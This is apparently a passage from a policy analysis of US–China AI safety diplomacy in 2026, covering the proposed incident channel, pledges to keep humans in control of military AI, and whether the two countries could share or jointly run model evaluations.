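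Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main risks, including rogue agents and non-state actors (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

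Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Shortly afterwards, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed the next session for November 27. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place, so it is uncertain whether it did.

The channel was still only a concept in late September, according to Huxiu. Huxiu's commentator wrote that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether each could set its own threshold for reporting one. China had not publicly named an agency to answer the line. The two governments have not agreed on which accidents to report, so they are a long way from agreeing on how many practice networks a model may break into before it counts as dangerous.

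The same commentary suggests a motive for the channel. In the spring of 2026, a US military analyst used an AI chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. CNN revealed the episode two days before the New York talks, though neither government has linked the two. A test of hacking skill would not have caught this error, which came from people relying on a chatbot's mistake. A government worried mainly about such episodes would want a telephone line before an evaluation agreement.

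The Shenzhen meeting produced broad promises. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general aim from Xi, that the two countries should keep AI "under human control."

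On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails. It is hard to know how much weight to give his new position, because he had also told the Shenzhen summit audience that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported.

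### What each side says about testing

Bessent has come closest to proposing cooperation on evaluations, by suggesting that the two countries exchange best practices for testing models before release. In the same speech, in New York on November 10, he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Instead of "best practices", ifeng's Chinese report of the speech, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), uses a word closer to "norms" or "specifications". That may only be a journalist's paraphrase, but exchanging specifications would be a bigger commitment, because an evaluator can run a test from a specification.

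Chinese officials have been friendlier but less specific. At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie Feng called for cooperation in trade, science and technology and for careful management of differences. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither is reported to have mentioned testing. Beijing might accept a bilateral exchange of methods but prefer that any formal recognition go through the UN, where the United States opposes global rules.

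Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, is the only named expert to compare AI to aviation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a secondhand Turkish account, reports that at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December he proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports for AI, as in civil aviation. He was arguing against calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, and did not mention accepting American findings. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told the forum that regulators should restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Tests for such behavior would fall under loss of control, which researchers in both countries already study. The article describes the Chinese experts as open to working with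 the United States on safety.

American officials also see safety partly as a matter of staying ahead. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories' lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in overseas data centers. If the United States expects its lead to protect it, it has less need for Chinese test reports. China, having heard its models called dangerous, has reason to expect that an honest report would bring new restrictions.

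Joint testing of public models is a more realistic place to begin than recognition, and it fits what Bessent has already proposed. Engineers who describe their methods to each other can check the descriptions by running the methods on a model that both can download. Such a test would need a decision by each government and perhaps a dozen staff. Joint testing of private models is about as unlikely as recognition of reassuring findings about them. The two governments could share warnings about dangerous models sooner than either, and they could use the planned incident channel to do so without any agreement on recognition.

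Even the modest version depends on relations that have little to do with AI. The dialogue operates under the trade consultation mechanism, and the truce that has steadied trade expires on January 10, 2027, Sky News Arabia reported in December. By December the two governments were again accusing each other of treating companies unfairly, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on the 14th and 15th.
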